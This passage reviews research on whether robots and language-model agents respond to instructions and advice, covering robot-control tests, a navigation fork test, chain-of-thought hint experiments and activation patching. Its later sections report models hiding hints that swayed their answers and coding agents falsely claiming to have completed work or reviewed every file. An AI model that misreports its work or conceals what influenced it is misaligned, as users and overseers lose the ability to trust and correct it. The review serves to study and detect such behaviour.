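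In another test, the robot had learned to put an apple and then a banana on a tray. When asked to start with the banana, it often still started with the apple. This instruction is closer to advice than the others, because the same fruit ends up on the tray in either order.

### Responding to words without following them

A robot can also fail without repeating the old task. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a coffee-making task in which a robot has to choose between a red object and a blue one, placed one above the other. The instruction identifies the target by either position or colour. The robot had seen all the objects and locations in training, but not every combination of layout and instruction. The table shows how often three models grasped the correct object.

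| Model | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |

A robot that ignored the colour words and always took the upper object would be right for one colour and wrong for the other, so it would average 50%. GR00T-N1.6 was nearly always wrong for both. The researchers explain that "red" was paired with a downward movement in training, so the word still sent the arm down after they moved the red object to the top. The instruction strongly influenced GR00T-N1.6, just as the porter's advice strongly influenced the earlier robot that always did the opposite. Being-H0.5 behaved more like a robot that favoured the upper object.

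All the percentages are multiples of five, so each may come from as few as 20 trials. That makes the differences for π0.5 hard to interpret, but GR00T's 5% is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, classified what π0.5 did in 381 runs with altered instructions or scenes. It repeated the original task in 52% of them and did a different, unrequested task from its training in another 15%. It did what the change required, or nearly did, in only 27%. A second person independently labelled 117 of the runs, and the two labellers agreed fairly well on which ones followed a familiar behaviour (κ = 0.78).

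The wrong tasks show that language had some effect on π0.5. The robot also used its cameras. In nine runs, Chen and colleagues kept the instruction the same, swapped the target object with another, and then shifted the other object, now in the target's old place, by 10 centimetres. Each time, the robot adjusted its reach to the shifted object, even though the instruction named the target. They conclude that the instruction selects a familiar movement and the cameras guide its execution, but the model does not use the two together to decide what to do.

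If a robot behaves differently when a tester changes its instruction, the instruction influences the robot, but the robot may not be following it. To check whether the robot is following it, the tester needs to know which actions the new instruction calls for.

### Two routes from one fork

*NAVBIND* (Sun, Xing and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that provides this information, using simulated buildings and the human-written directions from R2R and RxR. The agents can move forward, turn left, turn right or stop.

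They first looked for two routes that share a stretch of path and then separate at a fork. They split each route's directions at the fork and joined the first part of one route's directions to the second part of the other's. This gave them two sets of directions with the same beginning, each leading down a different branch that the robot could actually take.

Next, they replayed a correct run up to the fork, so the robot always arrived with the same position, camera images and past actions. There they gave it one set of directions or the other and recorded up to four of its next actions. They did this at 3,252 forks, counting a fork again if the robot reached it by a different route.

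They also measured how likely the model considered the correct actions for each branch, whichever actions it chose. For branch A, the gain from matching directions is

d(A) = average of [ ln p(action | directions for A) − ln p(action | directions for B) ],

where the average is over the correct actions for branch A. The gain for branch B swaps the two sets of directions, and the score for the fork is the mean of the two gains. A positive score means that, on balance, each branch becomes more likely when the directions call for it.

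The table applies this to four imaginary robots that can only turn left or right.

| Robot | Goes left when told "left" | Goes left when told "right" | Likeliest action changes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the directions | 60% | 60% | no | 0 |
| Responds weakly | 40% | 10% | no | 0.90 |
| Mostly follows | 90% | 30% | yes | 1.52 |
| Mostly does the opposite | 30% | 90% | yes | −1.52 |

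Checking only whether the robot's usual choice changed would not distinguish the robot that follows the directions from the one that does the opposite, or the weak response from no response. The score separates all four cases. Holding the history fixed also rules out the possibility that the robot matches the described route out of visual habit, which route-fidelity measures such as nDTW do not. Because both sets of directions make sense and both branches are passable, a difference is unlikely to come from confusion or an impossible request, although some of the joins between the two parts may read awkwardly.

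Sun and colleagues call this property "instruction-action binding", but Chen and colleagues use the term for nearly the opposite, where a model ties each instruction to a familiar movement.

### What the forks showed

Sun and colleagues tested four navigation models. The table below gives each model's published success rate on RxR in unfamiliar buildings, and the other columns come from the forks.

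| Model | Reaches the goal | Next actions change | Average score | Both branches gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uni-NaVid | 56.1% | 14.2% | 0.01 | 29.2% |
| StreamVLN | 54.4% | 67.6% | 0.84 | 80.4% |
| JanusVLN | 51.4% | 69.3% | 0.36 | 72.9% |
| FutureNav | 54.5% | 74.5% | 0.44 | 70.6% |

Uni-NaVid has the highest success rate but hardly responds to the directions at a fork. Matching directions made its correct actions only about 1% more likely on average, while they made StreamVLN's about 2.3 times as likely. Uni-NaVid also chooses its actions partly at random, so some of the 14.2% of actions that changed might have changed even if the directions had stayed the same.

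The other three models show that counting changed actions is not enough. FutureNav changed its actions more often than StreamVLN, but its average score was about half as high. Sun and colleagues suggest that FutureNav and JanusVLN may be less confident at forks, so a small shift in probability can change the action they choose.

These results show that a model can score comparatively well while barely responding to the instruction's words at a fork. Four models with success rates between 51% and 56% are not enough to establish how success and instruction following are related in general. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because JanusVLN and FutureNav choose one action at a time and get a new image after each, while the other two plan several actions from the same view.

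It is unclear how far Uni-NaVid's 29.2% is above chance. Sun and colleagues compare it with 25%, which assumes that the gains for the two branches are independent. The gains can't be independent at a simple choice between left and right. If "left" makes turning left more likely, "right" must make turning right more likely, so chance would give 50%. Actions that the two branches share lower the chance rate instead, because directions that make a shared action more likely for one branch make it less likely for the other.

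A robot can have a positive score and still take the wrong branch. In the imaginary example, the robot that responds weakly still usually goes right when told to go left. The published results include how often the two sets of directions led to different actions, but not how often those actions matched the directions.

StreamVLN responded more strongly when the branches required opposite turns (1.01) than when one went straight on and the other turned left (0.74) or right (0.84). Its response was also weaker when the completed part of the directions was longer, falling from 0.89 for the shortest third to 0.77 for the longest. A test that used only short directions and opposite turns would therefore overstate how strongly StreamVLN responds in general.

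Memorization of training routes may also affect the results. StreamVLN gave the correct actions a higher probability with a route's original directions than with spliced ones, and this advantage was about twice as large on training routes as in unfamiliar buildings. At 2,367 of the 3,252 forks, both sets of directions came from training routes. The test covers only the next four actions, so, like CIC, it misses later effects.

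### Remedies tested on changed instructions or scenes

Fang and colleagues tried to strengthen the effect of language while the robot is running. Their method predicts one movement with the instruction, a₁, and another without it, a₀, and then exaggerates the difference:

a = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀).

With ω = 1, the robot makes its ordinary movement a₁. Suppose the arm would move 10 centimetres to the right given the scene alone, and 4 centimetres given the instruction as well. With ω = 1.5, the value used for π0.5, the arm moves 10 + 1.5 × (4 − 10) = 1 centimetre to the right.

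The better version of this method uses a separately trained vision-only model for a₀. On LIBERO-CF, it raised π0.5's success at the requested tasks from 13.2% to 21.7% and lowered its completion of the old tasks from 60.9% to 36.2%. The robot therefore still completed the old task more often than the requested one. The method can only amplify whatever effect the words already have. If "red" sends the arm down regardless of where the red object is, amplifying that effect would presumably make the robot perform worse.

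Changing the training data addresses the cause more directly. Chen and colleagues added demonstrations in which the same instruction requires different movements because the scene is arranged differently, and trained on each one together with its counterpart. π0.5's success rate after objects swapped places rose from 36% to 59%. On a real robot arm, success with objects in new positions rose from 3 of 40 trials to 35 of 40, with the same number of demonstrations. These figures measure how well the robot applies one instruction to a new scene, not how it responds to a new instruction in the same scene.

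*Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) reports a larger improvement in a world action model, a related kind of robot model. Training the model to identify the object that a counterfactual instruction refers to raised its instruction-following success from 5.1% to 65.1%.

### From task instructions to optional advice

*Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing optional advice. It distinguishes instructions about what to do from instructions about how to do it. "Put the carrot on the plate" defines the task, while "grasp the carrot by its green end" is advice if success depends only on where the carrot ends up.

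The researchers collected failed runs from five models on simulated tasks. A Google model was given a video of each failure and wrote a correction of one or two sentences. The researchers checked 50 of these corrections by hand and found that 44 matched what had gone wrong. They then reran each failure from the same starting point in three ways: with the correction, with the correction inverted to give the opposite advice, and with no correction but a new random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices.

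| Models | Failed runs | New seed, no correction | Correction | Inverted correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three general models | 390 | 28.2% | 12.8% | 11.8% |
| Two models built to follow instructions better | 294 | 11.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% |

Retrying with a new seed rescued more failed runs than correcting the robot did. But that comparison is biased against the corrections, because the corrected runs kept the seed with which the robot had just failed, and without a correction it would presumably have failed again. The corrections therefore seem to have changed the outcome of about one in eight runs by the general models. Inverted corrections did so almost as often, so it hardly mattered whether the added words were right.

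For LangForce and the other model built to follow instructions better, corrections rescued about 20 runs and inverted corrections rescued about 10. The content of the corrections may have had some effect, but the difference was not statistically significant for either model.

Park and colleagues suspect the cause is how the training data are labelled. Standard datasets attach one instruction to a whole demonstration, so the words stay the same while the robot reaches, grasps and lifts. They retrained five kinds of model on the same demonstrations with added descriptions of the movement at each stage. In about 84% of episodes, the retrained robots moved in the direction that a correction specified. The figure was about 53% both for the original models and for models given the same amount of extra training without the new descriptions. Chance would give 50%. The retraining did not consistently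 improve task success.

They also built tasks that a robot can complete only by following the instruction about how to act, such as taking a specified path around a transparent barrier. None of the models, including the retrained ones, did this reliably. These results concern advice only indirectly, because scoring the path makes it part of the task. They still suggest that the 84% does not extend to harder or less familiar directions.

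Results for task instructions probably overstate how much a robot would respond to advice. Training penalises a model for misreading the task, at least where one scene has several tasks, as in LIBERO's Goal group. It rarely penalises a model for ignoring suggestions about how to move, because the demonstrations seldom contain any. A model wrote Park's corrections, and human advisers may phrase theirs differently. The directions at Sun's forks came from people, but they were describing routes in advance, not correcting a robot as it moved.

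A robot may also have a good reason to disregard a porter's suggestion, whereas disregarding the directions that define its task is a failure. The fork test can't distinguish a robot that considered and rejected the suggestion from one that never considered it, unless the tester also varies the quality of the advice.

Another difference is that the directions at Sun's forks can change the destination as well as the route. To test advice on its own, a tester could keep the instruction "bring the parcel to room 12", stop the delivery robot at a fork where both corridors lead there equally well, and change only which corridor the porter recommends. If the robot is more likely to take each corridor when the porter recommends it, the advice is influencing the robot as intended, even if the robot delivers every parcel either way.

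## What the agent says about the advice, and what its internals show

If a porter tells a robot to go left and it does, the porter can't repeat the same situation without the advice to see whether the robot used it. The easiest check is to ask the robot. An agent built on a language model will nearly always give an answer, but that answer may be wrong.

| | Robot credits the advice | Robot doesn't mention the advice |
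|---|---|---|
| Advice influenced the robot | "I went left because the porter told me to." It would otherwise have gone right. | "I went left because it was quieter." It would otherwise have gone right. |
| Advice did not influence the robot | "I went left because the porter told me to." It goes left every day. | "I went left because I always do." It goes left every day. |

The robot's account is misleading if it leaves out advice that influenced the robot or credits advice that didn't. A tester has to measure both errors, because a robot can avoid the first by ending every message with "as advised" and the second by never mentioning advice.

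### The hint experiment

Most research on this question looks for influence that a language model leaves out of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, follow a test from Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that suggested answers and other cues swayed models without appearing in their explanations. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a large version in four steps:

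1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a professor's supposed opinion.
3. Count a switch if the model changes its answer to the hinted one.
4. For the switches only, have another model judge whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The acknowledgement rate is the share of answer switches in which the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint. However, models also switch answers by chance. Chua and Evans found that this happened about 1% to 5% of the time, while their hints made reasoning models (models trained to write long chains of thought) switch about 10% to 30% of the time.

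Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer on 20 of 100 questions and acknowledges the hint in 12 of those cases, an acknowledgement rate of 60%. If 2 of the 20 switches would have happened without the hint, the hint caused 18. The corrected rate is 12/18, or 67%, if the model acknowledged the hint in neither of those 2 cases, and 10/18, or 56%, if it did in both.

Young doesn't make this correction, which matters most for weak hints. One hint told the model it had chosen the hinted answer in an earlier conversation, and models switched in only about 11% of runs. If chance switches were as common as in Chua and Evans's tests, they could account for between a tenth and nearly half of those switches.

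### How often models acknowledge hints

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested two reasoning models with six types of hint. Young reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young then tested 12 models with publicly available parameters, several of them newer, on 498 questions. The table gives the average rates for five similar hints. It leaves out the sixth, which only changed the order of the options and so added no text to acknowledge.

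| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the earlier study. Young suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement could explain the difference.

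The measured rate of acknowledgement also depends heavily on how the tester judges it. For the professor hint, the closest of the five to ordinary advice, the rate was 53.9% when a judge checked whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer. It was 97.3% under a second method, which counted phrases such as "the professor believes" as acknowledgement. The models apparently almost always mentioned the professor but presented the professor's opinion as a reason only about half the time.

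An adviser often sees only the final reply, which is less informative than the reasoning. In a rough keyword count, hints appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the replies. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets this as suppression, though short replies to multiple-choice questions may just leave out most of the reasoning.

Chua and Evans tested some cues that are more like real advice. When DeepSeek-R1 switched its answer after seeing a professor's opinion, it acknowledged the opinion 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a related model without reasoning training. When the cue was a long argument for an answer, R1's rate was 34%. When a user only objected and asked "Are you sure?", the rate was near 0% for every model.

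The hints in Young's experiment were also all wrong, so the results may not apply to good advice. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that pattern is general, agents rarely acknowledge advice that helps them.

In a more recent experiment, described in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) gave two small models personal stories and asked whether the author was in the wrong. Half the prompts included a mild suggestion from the user: "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." With the suggestion, accuracy fell from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma 4 E4B and from 72.3% to 62.5% for a small DeepSeek model. In 500 responses to prompts with the suggestion, a keyword search followed by a manual check found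 acknowledgements of it in 4 from Gemma and 113 from DeepSeek. These counts may be too low, and they include responses that the suggestion didn't change, so they aren't comparable with Young's rates.

### Whether silence makes the reasoning false

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a model's reasoning can be incomplete without being false. They separated two ways in which a hint can act. Let p(x, c) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer after question *x* and reasoning *c*. If x′ is the question with the hint, and c′ is the reasoning that the model wrote after seeing the hint, then

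direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c),

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c).

The indirect effect measures how the model's answer changes when it is given the altered reasoning without the hint. With the professor hint, this effect was above zero for all three small models tested on all three question sets, even though the reasoning didn't mention the hint. So the reasoning contributed to the answer and didn't only justify it afterwards.

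This is a good reason not to dismiss such reasoning as invented, but it doesn't help the porter much. The robot may write "the left corridor is quieter" and go left partly because of that sentence, even though it wrote the sentence only because the porter recommended the left corridor. The porter would still conclude that the advice had no effect.

Zaman and Srivastava also generated many responses to each question and checked whether at least one mentioned the hint. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 responses did so was close to 90%. A model can score high on this measure even if it rarely mentions the hint. If each response had only a 10% chance of mentioning it, at least one of 16 would do so 81% of the time, but an adviser normally reads just one. The judge they used was also poor at spotting mentions. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31%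 of the real ones.

An agent may find it even harder to report advice it received through training. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) found that ordinary training to follow a set of constraints made a model worse at reporting them. The experiment covered only one small model and five artificial constraints on recipes.

### Claiming to have followed advice

An agent can also say that it did what the adviser asked when it did not. A tester can often check this claim against the agent's files and commands without running the agent again.

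*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) describes a user who told an agent that a program's database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and reported that this ensured the tables would exist. When the user restarted the program, the same errors came back, because the new code discarded every database command it was supposed to run. The agent did edit the program in response to the correction, so its report was wrong only about the result.

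Yang and colleagues checked 435 work reports from real sessions against the preceding record and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. That figure covers all kinds of claims about the work, and no study in this report separately reports how often agents falsely claim to have applied a person's correction.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested claims of compliance more directly in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked agents to review every file in a collection and counted a file as covered if the agent saw even one line unique to it. This instruction defined the task, so it wasn't advice, but claiming to have followed it is the same kind of statement as claiming to have followed advice. The agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, they explicitly claimed a full review,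 and in another 27.5% they didn't disclose the gap.

The two kinds of misleading report, false claims and omissions, varied separately. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed full coverage in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs and admitted the gap in the other 25. Grok 4.6 made the false claim in only 8 of 82 incomplete runs but failed to mention the gap in 54. Counting only explicit false claims would have made Grok look far more honest than it was.

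An agent's admission that it fell short seems to deserve more trust than a claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build and improve other agents, found nine reports that the record didn't support, and all nine claimed completion. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. In one of the nine, Qwen3.6 wrote that all the citations in its work resolved, one round after a judge had told it that none matched.

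Advisers can therefore ask the agent for evidence for its claim, such as the changed line or a test result. Part of the checking can be automated. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports, the records and a guide to common discrepancies. Its average F1 score, which penalizes both missed problems and false alarms, was 93.06%, about 13 percentage points higher than when they only asked it to find unfaithful claims.

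### Finding the advice inside the agent

Researchers with access to a model's internals don't have to rely on its statements. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each word or part of a word. Most current language models pass information between positions in the text through a mechanism called attention. The output of one attention unit at position *i* is

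Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ,

where vⱼ is the information available from position *j*. The weights αᵢⱼ add up to 1 and determine how much the unit takes from each position.

A large weight on the word "left" shows that the unit took information from that word, but not that the information affected the choice. If the information raised the robot's scores for left and right equally, the robot would act as before. Later computations could also cancel the information's effect. A small weight isn't good evidence that the robot ignored the word either, because the information may already have passed to other positions.

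Zaman and Srivastava converted the attention units' outputs into the nearest words. Terms related to the professor hint appeared, often near the word "answer" or at the start of a reasoning step, even when the written reasoning never used them. This suggests that the hint was still present inside the model, but they needed the separate test of direct and indirect effects to show that it influenced the answer.

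A probe is a small program trained to predict something from a model's activations, such as whether the porter said "left" or "right". If it predicts correctly in new cases, the activations contain that information in some form. The porter's advice has to be random during the test. If the porter says "left" whenever the left corridor is clear, the probe may be relying on information from the robot's camera instead of the advice.

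Even a valid probe shows only that the model represents the advice. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) studied questions with an unstated requirement, such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, when the car has to be there to be washed. Probes detected whether the requirement applied, with 94.5% accuracy in Qwen3-14B and 88.0% in GPT-OSS-20B. But the strength of the probe's signal correlated only weakly with how strongly each model favoured the right answer (about 0.13 and 0.22, respectively).

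### Swapping activations between runs

Activation patching tests whether an internal state affects what the agent does. *PatchLens* (2026) explains how a researcher runs the model on one prompt, then on a slightly different one, and then repeats the second run with an activation copied from the first. If the output moves towards the first run's output, the copied activation caused the change.

For the robot, the two prompts could differ only in the porter's advice.

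| Run | Probability of going left |
|---|---|
| "Go left" | 0.8 |
| "Go right" | 0.3 |
| "Go right", with one activation copied from the "go left" run | 0.6 |

The copied activation restores (0.6 − 0.3)/(0.8 − 0.3), or 60%, of the difference. The first two rows already show that the advice influences the robot, and anyone can measure those without looking inside the model. Patching also shows which part of the model that influence passes through. Attention and probes alone can't show this, because neither involves changing something in the model and observing the result.

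Li and colleagues copied activations from prompts that stated the hidden requirement into prompts that left it out. In Qwen3-14B, this increased the log-odds of the right answer over the tempting one by 6.38 on average, multiplying the odds by about 590. In GPT-OSS-20B, the change was −0.07, practically nothing, even though the probe had detected the requirement in that model.

They conclude that GPT-OSS-20B represents the requirement without using it. However, stating the requirement in the prompt raised that model's accuracy from 76.5% to 94.1%, while adding an irrelevant sentence lowered it to 69.4%. The stated requirement did influence the model, but not through the one activation they copied. They acknowledge that copying activations at several layers might work where copying one failed. A failed patch is therefore weak evidence that advice had no influence.

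*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that patching can also mislead when a copied activation is incompatible with its new context, or when several parts of the model do the same job. It recommends copying unrelated activations as a control and checking whether removing the supposedly important activation destroys the behaviour.

Im and colleagues used random patches as such a control when they traced the effect of the user's suggestion. They kept each written response fixed and calculated the model's probabilities for every next word with and without the suggestion. The difference between two sets of probabilities *p* and *q* was

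Σ p ln(p/q),

averaged over the response. They then copied activations at the closing question and at line breaks, spaces or punctuation, where an earlier analysis had suggested that the influence was concentrated.

This removed 16.2% of the difference for Gemma and 19.3% for the DeepSeek model. Copying the same number of activations at random positions always removed much less. The suggestion therefore influenced the models partly through these positions, even though few responses acknowledged it. Measuring only the attention from the answer to the words of the suggestion could miss this part of its influence, because it passed through other positions.

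More than 80% of the difference remained, so the patches located only part of the influence. The study covers one suggestion and two small models. Advisers who use a commercial agent usually can't see its activations, so they can't patch them.

### A useful account of a rejection

Agents that reject advice often do so unclearly. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that when language models correct a user's false statement, they mix agreement with disagreement, which hides the correction. If a robot replies to a porter's advice with "Great suggestion, the left corridor is often quieter, though conditions vary," the porter can't tell whether the robot took the advice.

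A useful account identifies which part of the advice the agent rejected, why, and what it did instead. For example, the robot could write: "I did not take the left corridor because a bed was blocking it. I took the right corridor and slowed down at the door, as you asked." The porter can see that the robot rejected only the route, and can move the bed. A preference tree like those Verma and colleagues built can show which of the adviser's choices the agent's reward contradicts, but not why.

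Each part of the robot's message needs a different check. Its recorded route shows whether it went right and slowed down, and its camera images show whether there was a bed, but neither shows that the bed was the reason. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models sometimes justify answers without disclosing the biases behind them, even without a planted hint. To test the stated reason, someone has to clear the corridor and repeat the advice. If the robot still goes right, the bed was probably not the reason for its route.
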